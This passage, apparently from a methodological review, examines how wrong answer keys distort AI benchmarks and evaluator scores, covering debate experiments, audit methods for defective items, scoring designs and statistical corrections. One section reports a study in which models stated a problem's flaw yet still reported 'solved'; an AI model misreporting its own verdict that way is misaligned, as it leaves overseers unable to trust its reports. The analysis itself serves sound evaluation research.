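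When the key marks a flawed answer as correct, a critic that objects to it may well be right, but the test counts the objection as a false alarm. If 17 of every 40 "correct" answers are flawed, a perfect critic would have a measured false alarm rate of 43%. The researchers had planned to go ahead only if 95% of these answers were correct. They ran the test anyway, but sensibly presented the case study as a description that doesn't prove anything about the judges.

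The flawed key accounts for only a small part of Claude Opus 4.5's false alarm rate. When Claude also saw a record of which clauses were in force, it objected to 37 of the 42 supposedly correct answers, or 88%. If the share of flawed answers was the same among those 42, about 18 were flawed and 24 were sound. Even if Claude objected to all 18 flawed answers, it also objected to 19 of the 24 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 79%.

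Shah and colleagues based their main experiment on a much better key, the official index of internet standards, in which the publisher records whether a newer document replaces an older one or only updates it. Some false alarms in that experiment are still open to dispute. RFC 8210 describes version 1 of a protocol for exchanging routing data and updates RFC 6810 without replacing it. All four judges objected to an answer that cited RFC 6810. They were wrong according to the publisher's record, but the question was which document specifies the protocol, and many readers would want the newer version.

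The results in this experiment depend even more on which objections are counted. When the judges had the text of both documents, three of the four objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never on the grounds that the document had been replaced. Counting every objection gives these three judges false alarm rates of 40% to 46%, while counting only objections about replacement gives zero. A critic's stated reason is often the only way to tell whether it noticed a flaw in the answer or invented one.

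### Debate experiments

When two models debate before a judge and one always defends the keyed answer, the debate is like a JudgeBench pair with arguments added, and a wrong key spoils it in the same two ways.

Faulty keys hide some of the benefit of debate. Suppose a judge finds the right answer 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a debate. On inverted questions, the judge would score 40% and 20%, so a real gain from debate would appear as a loss of the same size. If 10% of the questions are inverted, measured accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, a gain of 16 points where the real gain is 20. On questions where neither answer is right, the judge's choice shows only which model argued more persuasively, so these questions can't help the experiment distinguish persuasion from truth, which is its purpose.

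Experimenters can exclude disputed questions more easily from some sources than from others. GPQA Diamond already requires specialists to agree with the key. For MMLU, an experimenter can use the questions that passed the MMLU-Redux checks. QuALITY's questions are about long passages, so a reader with enough time can settle many disputes by checking the passage, though questions about a character's motives may stay open.

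Researchers have to exclude defective questions before the debates, or at least without regard to their outcome. If they re-examine only the questions on which the judge went against the key, and drop the defective ones, they remove wrong keys that counted against debate but keep those the judge agreed with, which counted in its favour. They will then overstate how well debate works, even if every exclusion is correct.

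## Finding defective items

Specialists rarely have time to read thousands of questions, so most audits start with a quick search for suspect items and send only those to experts. The search's precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, and its recall is the share of all defective items that it flags. High precision saves the experts' time, but a search with high precision can still miss most of the defective items.

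### When every model rejects the key

The simplest way to find defective items is to have several models answer every question and flag those where all the models choose the same option and the key gives another. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) summarises their work. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69, all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

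Yue and Vance have settled 63 of the 69 cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one has no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose a different option from the models. Of the 63 errors, 34 were already known from MMLU-Redux and 29 were new. Even if the key proves right in all six open cases, the search's precision will be 91%.

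One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the US imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall, but the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models' answer is correct, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

Recall was much worse. Of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions, the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34, or 40%. Requiring unanimity misses a wrong key if even one model agrees with it. If each model independently rejected 93% of wrong keys, all twelve would reject only 0.93¹² = 42% of them. Under the same assumption, flagging every key that at least ten of the twelve reject would catch 95%. The real gain would be smaller because models tend to make the same mistakes, and the looser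 rule would also flag more correct keys.

Two incomplete searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. Unanimity exposed 40% of the wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected. If it exposed the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it exposed imply about 158 in the 5,406 questions, or 2.9%. The two searches together found 114, so about 44 would remain unfound. This estimate assumes that both searches covered all the questions and missed errors independently. Both probably caught the most obvious errors, so the real total is likely to be higher.

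### Why some panels agree on wrong answers

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found unanimity less reliable in *Unanimously Wrong*. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered each medical exam question eight times. On three question sets, all eight answers agreed for 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong by the key. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong by the key.

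These percentages measure something different from Yue and Vance's. Yue and Vance checked how many keys were wrong among those that unanimous answers contradicted. Wang and colleagues looked at all unanimous answers and counted every contradiction of the key as the model's mistake. On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers contradicted the key. If 3% of those 746 keys were wrong and the model contradicted every wrong one, wrong keys would explain 22 of the 100 contradictions. Flagging all 100 would then have a precision of 22%, compared with at least 91% for Yue and Vance.

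Much of the gap comes from the make-up of the panels. Eight runs of one model share the same training, so they can all repeat the same error, while models from three companies differ at least somewhat in their data and methods. Skill also matters, because when a weak model's answer differs from the key, the model is usually wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of similar size built for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers.

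Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with a Gemma judge. They were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 MMStar questions, 8.9% of the set, on which their models unanimously rejected the answer key. They call these only candidates for review, which is wise with a panel of three small models. On 17 of the questions, only two of the three had given a readable answer.

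An auditor can also test a unanimous answer by showing the model evidence against it. Wang and colleagues retrieved documents containing such evidence for each answer and had the model reconsider. It abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Without documents, the instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 MedQA answers, so the changes came from the evidence. But the model kept about three quarters or more of the wrong answers, so an answer it keeps may well be a shared mistake.

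### Do stronger models move towards the key?

A vote that counts every model equally ignores how good each one is. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from exam research, uses that information. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and, for each item, a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. When Land and Bikel apply it to benchmarks, the test-takers are models and a "correct" answer is one that matches the key. Their curve is

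*P*(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *a* is the steepness of the curve, and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two limits. The lower limit *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, about 0.25 if it guesses among four options. The upper limit *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.

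A hard question with a correct key has a high *b*, so its curve rises only at higher abilities but still approaches 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models stop matching it and *d* is close to 0. The following values use *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, with the average model's ability set to 0.

| Model's ability | Chance of matching a sound key (*d* = 1) | Chance of matching a wrong key (*d* = 0) |
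|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 91% | 3% |

Nearly all the evidence about which kind of key an item has comes from strong models' answers, because weak models match both kinds about equally often.

Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items whose results fit the general ranking of models, so that bad items do not distort the scale. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve with *d* = 1 and again with *d* = 0. They flag the item if the observed answers are more probable under the second curve.

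Suppose four of ten weaker models match a key but only one of ten stronger models does. The best-fitting curve that never falls is a flat line at 25%, the overall share of matches. A falling curve can pass through 40% for the weaker group and 10% for the stronger one. The log-probability of the twenty answers is −11.2 for the flat line and −10.0 for the falling curve, so the falling curve fits better and the item goes on the list.

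Direct estimates of *d* are hard to rank because nearly all of them are near one of the extremes, and the fitting program can settle on a poor solution. Flagging only low estimates can therefore miss defective items. One mislabelled item in RewardBench 2 got an estimate of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although the forced comparison clearly favoured the falling curve.

Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 items. Excluding items where the better answer is a matter of taste, precision was 98% among the 100 most suspicious items and 95% among the top 200. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, had 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all models counted equally. Most of the benefit therefore comes from relying on strong models, which an auditor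 can do without the statistical software.

The advantage over the cruder count disappears when there are few models. The table shows how precision among the top 100 items changed as Land and Bikel removed models while keeping the full range of abilities.

| Models in the panel | Item response method | Rejections by the ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
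| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% (all seven) |

All these percentages rely on GPT-5.4 to judge the labels, because checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. A precision of 95% means that GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the flagged labels to be wrong. GPT-5.4 may well agree with the strong models whose answers produced the flags. Removing it from the panel left precision at 98% in the top 100, but that does not rule out mistakes common to strong models.

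The method can also flag questions whose keys are correct. On a very hard question, weak models may guess and match the key a quarter of the time, while strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. The curve then falls even though the key is right. Land and Bikel acknowledge this and treat the questions on their list as candidates for review, without relabelling any based on the curve.

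The figures also imply modest recall. GPT-5.4 objected to about 710 flagged items and roughly 550 unflagged ones, so the method found little more than half of the total, even though the 550 were only 3% of the unflagged items. The method has to skip items on which every model gives the same answer, but a unanimity check covers those, so it makes sense to run both.

### Questions that don't fit the rest of the test

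Truong and colleagues use a related idea that does not require fitting a curve to each item. If a test measures a single ability, models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. They prove that when the total score captures everything the test shows about a model's ability, scores on any two questions should be positively correlated. A question that has low or negative correlations with the others is suspect, because the better models are losing points on it.

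For example, a prompt in AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, is full of slang and asks for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that didn't know the slang and wrote a story about a bird scored higher than models that understood the request.

Truong and colleagues had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of them. Land and Bikel's figure is higher, at 95%, but it covers only their top 200 items, about 1% of those they analysed, whereas 50 questions are 5% to 20% of all but one of Truong and colleagues' benchmarks. Land and Bikel's full list covers about 5% of their items, and its precision is 81% even when matters of taste count as faults. Truong and colleagues also relied on human reviewers and included grading faults, so neither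 method is clearly better.

Truong and colleagues tried three such statistics on GSM8K, and each flagged some invalid questions that the others missed. Reviewing every question flagged by any of the three finds more faults, while reviewing only those flagged by all three wastes less of the experts' time. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because many models from one developer add little independent evidence. The assumption that a test measures a single ability can also fail. A sound question that needs an unusual skill may correlate poorly with the rest of a broad science test and be flagged for review.

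### Models and experts as auditors

The statistical methods need results from many models, but an auditor can instead have one strong model read each question with its key. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, their keys and some sample responses, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. Most of those were grading faults, which are much easier to spot than a wrong key in virology.

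In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 answer keys. This audit is a better test because, besides the suspect questions, it included as controls 60 random questions on which all twelve of the study's models had matched the key.

| Questions | Checked | Objections that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer defensible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
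| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models matched | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controls show that Opus does not object to everything it reads. The table also shows that the meaning of a flag depends heavily on the panel and the subject. When twelve models all chose the same answer over an MMLU key, the key was almost always wrong. Here all twelve missed 107 questions, and Opus's objection amounted to a wrong or outdated key in only 19 of them. The difference is partly because these models did not all have to choose the same wrong option, and partly because medical questions so often have a second defensible answer.

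Zero objections in 60 controls is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 5%, because when none of *n* randomly chosen items has a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Up to about 70 of the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models matched the key could therefore be defective, which is more than Opus found among the 107 that all twelve missed. The audit also did not sample another 1,076 questions, on which the leading models agreed but some of the twelve matched the key and others did not.

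A model can also suggest repairs. Brunello and colleagues had models judge whether each formula in FOLIO and MALLS correctly translated its sentence, and suggest a new one if it did not. The models could also mark a translation as uncertain, because a sentence may have more than one fair translation. Human reviewers then started with the formulas the models had rejected. This way, 90% of FOLIO's annotations were correct after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the instances. Without guidance, they would have had to review more than 76% to reach the same level.

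Better targeting alone cannot explain that saving. Only 57.5% of the formulas were correct to begin with, so human review of 20% could have raised that share to at most 77.5%, even if every one reviewed had been faulty. The rest of the improvement must come from the model's own unchecked repairs. Such repairs are acceptable in a training set but risky in a test of evaluators, because each one puts one model's reading into the key, which favors evaluators that share it.

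Two other results support the procedure. Gemma 4 rejected only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas, so reviewers spent little time rechecking correct items. Brunello and colleagues also ran the procedure on 213 student translations that were already correct, and it introduced very few errors. This check is worth copying because many automatic repairs would make a good dataset worse.

Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to find badly written items. A model checks each question against 19 rules from education research, such as stating the problem clearly, having one right answer and making the distractors plausible. BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of the question and tests whether models can use shallow clues to pick the keyed answer from the options alone. These checks find ambiguous questions, overlapping options and items whose keys an evaluator could have memorised. However,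 a clearly written question with a wrong key can easily pass them. The sulfuric acid item, for example, would satisfy the clarity rules whether its key was B or C.

Many writing faults don't make the answer key wrong. Some of BenchMarker's rules forbid "none of the above" or require numerical options to be in order, and a question that breaks them can still have one right answer. Its model judges are also only moderately reliable. GPT-5's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.50 on benchmark questions and 0.30 on exam questions written by educators. On the exam questions, GPT-5 was right about 87% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have been right 93% of the time. BenchMarker is therefore more useful for comparing whole benchmarks than for deciding whether to drop a particular item.

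Exam boards reuse questions, so an auditor can search for defective items without a model by looking for copies of the same question with different keys. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) did this for Taiwanese exams and found 27 apparent conflicts, but manual checks showed that only two were real. In 14 cases, the extracted text had lost a figure, such as a heart trace, and the keys differed because the copies used different figures. In nine, the keyed letter was the same and only spacing or punctuation differed. Of the other two apparent conflicts, one arose because the examiners had rewritten the options, and the other because the question referred to a patient described elsewhere.

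Changing all 27 keys would have done more harm than good. Still, the 14 questions missing their figures and the one missing its patient description are defective for a model that sees only the text, even though their official keys are right. The search also cannot find a wrong key if the examiners repeated it every year or used the question only once.

Experts have to decide whether the items these searches find are defective, and an expert who sees the key first may find reasons to accept it. For new medical and legal benchmarks, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second expert answers each question without seeing the first expert's answer. A third expert reviews any disagreement and can change the wording or the key. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often because a condition was missing. An expert who had seen the key first would probably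 have missed some of these problems. The procedure still misses a question on which both experts make the same mistake.

### Reviewing only what models miss

Nearly all these searches begin with answers that disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models on statistics exams, for example, checked a multiple-choice key only if at most one model had matched it. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam, and corrected them before the analysis. A wrong key that two or more models had matched would have stayed in the test.

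As in debate experiments, reviewing only the items where a model disagrees with the key inflates scores, because it leaves in place the wrong keys that the model agrees with. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts, and 60 of the labels used to score them are false. The evaluator rightly disagrees with 40 of the false labels and wrongly agrees with the other 20. It also gives the right verdict on 880 of the 940 answers with true labels, so its true accuracy is (880 + 40)/1,000, or 92%.

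| Points from | Original labels | After review of its apparent errors | After review of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts where the label was true | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| False labels that it disagreed with | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| False labels that it agreed with | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 94% | 92% |

The original labels understate the evaluator's accuracy by two points, and the one-sided review overstates it by two, although every correction was right.

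Reviewing only one evaluator's apparent errors distorts comparisons even more. Suppose a second evaluator also has a true accuracy of 92%, but disagrees with all 60 false labels and is right on 860 of the other 940 items. It scores 86% on the original labels. If the researchers review only the first evaluator's apparent errors, they correct 40 labels, which raises the first evaluator's score to 94% and the second's to 90%. The gap is still four points, although the two are equally accurate, because the second evaluator still loses credit on 20 items that it got right and the first got wrong.

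Reviewing every item that any evaluator got wrong according to the key would remove this unfairness. It would not find false labels that match every evaluator's verdict, which may be common if the evaluators were trained on the same sources. For the same reason, researchers should be careful about correcting a key with one panel of models and then testing closely related models as evaluators.

### A random sample reviewed blind

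A random sample avoids this bias, because every item has the same chance of selection whatever the models answered. It also gives an estimate of the defect rate, which a list of suspect items cannot do alone. Suppose experts review 200 randomly chosen items and find 12 defective. The estimated rate is 6%. With *p* = 0.06, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 3.5% to 10.2%

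In a benchmark of 5,000 items, that interval corresponds to about 170 to 510 defective items. To halve its width, the experts would have to check roughly four times as many items. If they found 48 defects in 800 items, the interval would be 4.6% to 7.9%.

The sample has to come from the items used to test the evaluators. An average for all of MMLU is a poor estimate for its virology questions, as the earlier figures for that subject show. Reviewers should answer each question before they see the key, and they should not know what the models answered or whether a search flagged the item. Otherwise they may look harder for faults where a strong model disagreed with the key, which reintroduces the bias the sample was meant to avoid.

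Reviewers' mistakes matter most when few of a benchmark's items are defective. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of defective items and wrongly object to 3% of sound ones. If 1% of the items are defective, they will object to about 3.8% of all items (0.8% correctly and 2.97% wrongly), nearly four times the true defect rate. Most of their objections will be mistaken, so a second expert has to judge each one before the item is counted as defective.

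Random review is a slow way to find defective items to repair, since at a defect rate of 6% experts read about 17 items for each defective one. A sensible compromise is to review every item that a search flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a search flags 250 of 5,000 items, and 200 of them prove defective. The experts also read 300 of the 4,750 unflagged items and find six defective, or 2%, which implies about 95 defective items in the unflagged group. The estimated total is then 295 defective items, or 5.9% of all items, and the search's estimated recall is 68%.

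This takes 550 reviews and finds 206 defective items to repair, while a plain random sample of the same size would find about 32. The interval for the defect rate is also somewhat narrower, roughly 4.9% to 8.1% compared with 4.2% to 8.2%. The uncertainty now comes entirely from the unflagged items, so any extra reviews should go there.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a design of this kind to check medical claims that an AI verifier had accepted. An expert reviewed 100 of these claims blind, some chosen at random and some because a second AI judge had disputed them. Five were wrong, with an error rate of 27.3% among the disputed claims and 2.2% among the random ones. Because disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample, each group was weighted by its real size. This gave an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with an interval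 from 0.7% to 6.7%, or an estimated 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted.

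## Scoring designs that limit the damage

Once an audit finds defective items, the benchmark's makers have to decide how to score them. No single treatment suits every fault, and each can favour some evaluators over others.

| Treatment | Fault it suits | Bias it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | wrong key | favours evaluators that resemble whoever proposed the new key |
| Remove the item | question that nobody can repair | makes the test easier if hard topics have more defects |
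| Accept several answers | unclear question with a few defensible readings | favours evaluators that approve too readily |
| Score against the spread of expert opinion | disputed answer | favours evaluators that predict opinion well |

### Treating the items an audit has found

Correcting a wrong key keeps the item in the test and leaves its difficulty unchanged. The main risk, as with any repair by models, is that it favors evaluators that resemble those models.

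Badly written questions often have to be removed. Of 3,062 questions in fourteen text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues relabelled 26 and removed 310. One of the removed questions was about a curve but was missing the equations that described it, so repairing it would have meant writing a new problem.

Removing defective items makes a test easier if the hard items are more often defective. Suppose evaluators judge 500 easy answers and 500 hard ones, and 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones are defective. An evaluator that is right on 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones has an accuracy of 85% on the intended equal mix. After the removals, 490 easy and 400 hard items remain, and its accuracy rises to 86%. Calculating accuracy separately for the easy and hard items and then averaging the two results gives 85% again, provided that the items removed from each group were no harder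 than those that remain.

That remedy fails if it removes most of one type of question. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, to check whether models abstain. Many of these are ambiguous or nonsensical, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker produced by changing "is" to "isn't". Vendrow and colleagues had good reason to drop such questions, but the cleaned set is a weaker test of whether models abstain.

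Accepting several answers keeps an unclear item in the test, but it raises the score an evaluator can get by approving everything. An evaluator that judges all four options of an item and approves each one scores 25% if the key accepts one answer and 50% if it accepts two. Test makers should therefore state the reading of the question that makes each extra answer right, and they shouldn't add an answer merely because many solvers chose it.

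For a disputed answer, the makers can ask the evaluator for a probability and compare it with the division among experts. Let *r* be the share of experts who consider the answer right and *p* the evaluator's probability that it is right. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between *p* and each expert's view, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Averaged over the experts, the penalty is

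*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

If three of five specialists approve the answer, the penalty is lowest, at 0.24, when the evaluator reports *p* = 0.6. The penalty is 0.40 for reporting certainty that the answer is right and 0.60 for reporting certainty that it is wrong. The scoring therefore rewards an evaluator for reporting the dispute. If the test allows only "right" or "wrong" and gives credit for the share of specialists who agree, an evaluator scores best by siding with the majority.

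An evaluator scored against a panel's votes earns points by predicting what specialists think. If five experts split three to two and the two dissenters are correct, an evaluator that agreed with them receives the largest penalty. Five experts are also a small panel, since three out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 23% to 88%. It seems safer to report disputed items separately than to include them in an accuracy score.

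### A third verdict

Evaluators can also report defects if the test allows a third verdict, "the question is defective". But the obvious scoring rule, one point for every correct verdict, gives them little reason to use it.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 60 of them defective, and three evaluators take it. When they give an ordinary verdict on a sound item, they are right 90% of the time. One evaluator gives every item the third verdict, "defective," and another never uses it. The last, a selective evaluator, flags 70% of the defective items and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones.

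| Evaluator | Points out of 1,000 | Defective items flagged | Sound items flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "defective" | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never "defective" | 846 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Selective | 846 | 70% | 5% | 65 points |

The selective evaluator gains 42 points for the defects it finds but loses about 42 that it would otherwise have earned on the 47 sound items it flags, so its skill at finding defects does not raise its score. A penalty for false flags would discourage overuse of the verdict but strengthen the incentive never to use it.

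The last column gives the share of defective items flagged minus the share of sound items flagged. This solves the problem because both extreme policies get zero whatever the defect rate. The makers can report this difference next to the accuracy on sound items. If they need a single figure, they can pair each sound item with a defective twin and give a point only when the evaluator flags the twin and judges the sound item correctly. The extreme policies again score zero, while the selective evaluator earns 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 60% of the points, if its errors on the two items are independent.

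*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used such pairs to test 14 solvers on mechanics. Each of 30 sound problems was paired with a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption, for example by setting a load greater than the beam could carry. Solvers had to end every reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

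One model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, more than Claude Opus 4.8 (7) or Sonnet 5 (3). But it also rejected 14 of the sound ones, and the only reason it gave was that the calculations were hard to do by hand. If the test had included only flawed problems, the model would have received credit for detecting flaws it never mentioned.

*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a dental study in which GPT-4 found 12 of 44 flaws that experts had identified, including only one of six wrong or missing answers. All 43 items in that count were defective, so we can't use it to estimate how often GPT-4 would object to a sound question.

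A model may also notice a flaw that its verdict doesn't show. Three recent models in Yang and Wang's experiment failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". The researchers later retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones. An evaluator judging answers could react the same way as these models did when solving problems, so it makes sense to measure its accuracy on sound items both with and without the third verdict.

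Pairs also make defects far more common than in ordinary use. When half the items are defective, 93% of the selective evaluator's flags are correct, but when 6% are defective, only 47% of its flags are correct.

### Correcting a score by calculation

Often a tester knows roughly how many labels are false but not which ones. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the false labels, the tester can invert the earlier formula for apparent accuracy and estimate the true accuracy *A*:

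*A* = (apparent accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If an evaluator agrees with 88% of the labels and 5% of the labels are false, its estimated accuracy is (0.88 − 0.05)/0.90 = 92.2%. If an audit narrows the false share only to between 3% and 8%, the estimate ranges from 90.4% to 95.2%, before accounting for sampling error in the 88%.

The result can exceed 100%. An apparent accuracy of 96% with 6% of labels false gives 102%. Chance may explain a small excess, but a large one means that *e* is too high or that the evaluator agrees with some of the key's false labels.

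Shared mistakes can also spoil the correction without producing an impossible number. Evaluator A in the earlier example agreed with 80% of the wrong keys, and evaluator B with only 10%. With 6% of labels false, the formula gives these results:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent accuracy | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| After the correction | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| True accuracy | 87.7% | 95.6% |

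The correction still ranks the worse evaluator first and raises the error in its score from 3.6 points to 9.2. It assumes that evaluator A lost points on most of the false labels, but A gained points on most of them.

A tester who knows *s*, the share of false labels that the evaluator agrees with, can do better. If *d* is the share of labels that are false,

true accuracy = apparent accuracy + *d*(1 − 2*s*)

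This correction recovers both true accuracies in the table, but estimating *s* requires a random sample of false labels. A list of keys that strong models reject would leave out the mistakes that models share with the key, so the estimate of *s* would be too low. At a defect rate of 6%, experts would have to review about 670 random items to find 40 false labels. Even then, an estimate of 80% for *s* would be uncertain by about 12 points, which moves the corrected accuracy by 1.5 points.

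### Correcting for a fallible judge

Epidemiologists have a more general version of this correction. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. Positive results come from sick people whom the test detects and from healthy people whom it wrongly flags. If θ is the share of people who are sick, then

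share positive = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula for *A* is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − *e*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the estimator to solvers graded by a model. A "positive" is an answer that the judge approves, and θ is the solver's true accuracy. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set gives its sensitivity and specificity. The judge from the earlier example approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. If it approves 72% of a solver's answers, the solver's estimated accuracy is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 70%.

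A small calibration set can make a corrected estimate almost useless. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues analyze a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people known not to have HIV.

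The judge also has to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's *J*, is small. A 2-point error in the approval rate becomes a 3.3-point error in the estimate when *J* is 0.6, and a 20-point error when *J* is 0.1.

More important here, the estimator treats the calibration labels as true. Consider again the perfect critic on 1,000 answers, where 6% of the keys were wrong. By those labels, the critic approves 99.9% of right answers but rejects only 46.2% of wrong ones. Suppose a tester puts these rates into the formula and then has the critic grade another solver, whose true accuracy is 80%. The critic approves exactly 80% of the answers, and the formula "corrects" this to

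(0.80 + 0.462 − 1) / (0.999 + 0.462 − 1) = 57%

The uncorrected figure was right.

Part of this error comes from reusing one solver's calibration for another, which is safe only if the judge's measured error rates hold for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* contrasts this with prediction-powered inference, which needs labelled answers from the particular solver under test. In its simplest form, the method adjusts the judge's overall approval rate by the difference between the human and judge approval rates on a random sample. If the judge approves 72% of all answers, and on the sample people approve 69% and the judge 73%, the estimate is 72% − 4 points = 68%. The tester doesn't need to model how the judge errs. But if the sample's labels come from a faulty key, the estimate will approach the score under that key instead of the true score.

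### Estimating errors without a trusted key

Latent class models treat the truth as unknown and infer it from how several fallible sources agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records, where observers may disagree and the true answer is unknown. The calculation starts from a provisional truth, such as the majority answer, and estimates each observer's error rates against it. It then re-estimates the truth, giving more weight to reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. In a benchmark, the answer key could serve as one observer and several experts or models as the others.

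Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two fallible tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if they are used on two groups where the disease is not equally common. Each group yields four counts (both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement), which give three independent proportions. The two groups therefore give six proportions, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each group.

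Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infected people. The sanatorium study had also measured these rates directly in 362 patients whose infection was confirmed by laboratory culture, and found 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures agree closely, but the direct measurements come from the same study as much of the model's data, and they check only missed cases, not false alarms.

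For an AI evaluator, the key and the evaluator would be the two tests, and answers from a weak solver and a strong one could be the two groups. Hui and Walter mention a similar case from 1971, in which researchers overstated the errors of a computer's diagnoses by taking the physician's diagnosis as correct. But their model assumes that the two tests err independently, which they consider reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. An evaluator and a key that draw on the same textbooks have related bases, so their errors may not be independent. If an evaluator repeated every error in the key and judged everything else correctly, it would never disagree with the key, and the model would estimate that neither ever errs.

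The model also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. An evaluator may break this assumption too, because a strong solver's mistakes are usually harder to spot. The equations have a second solution in which right and wrong are swapped, so the tester also has to assume that the key is better than chance.

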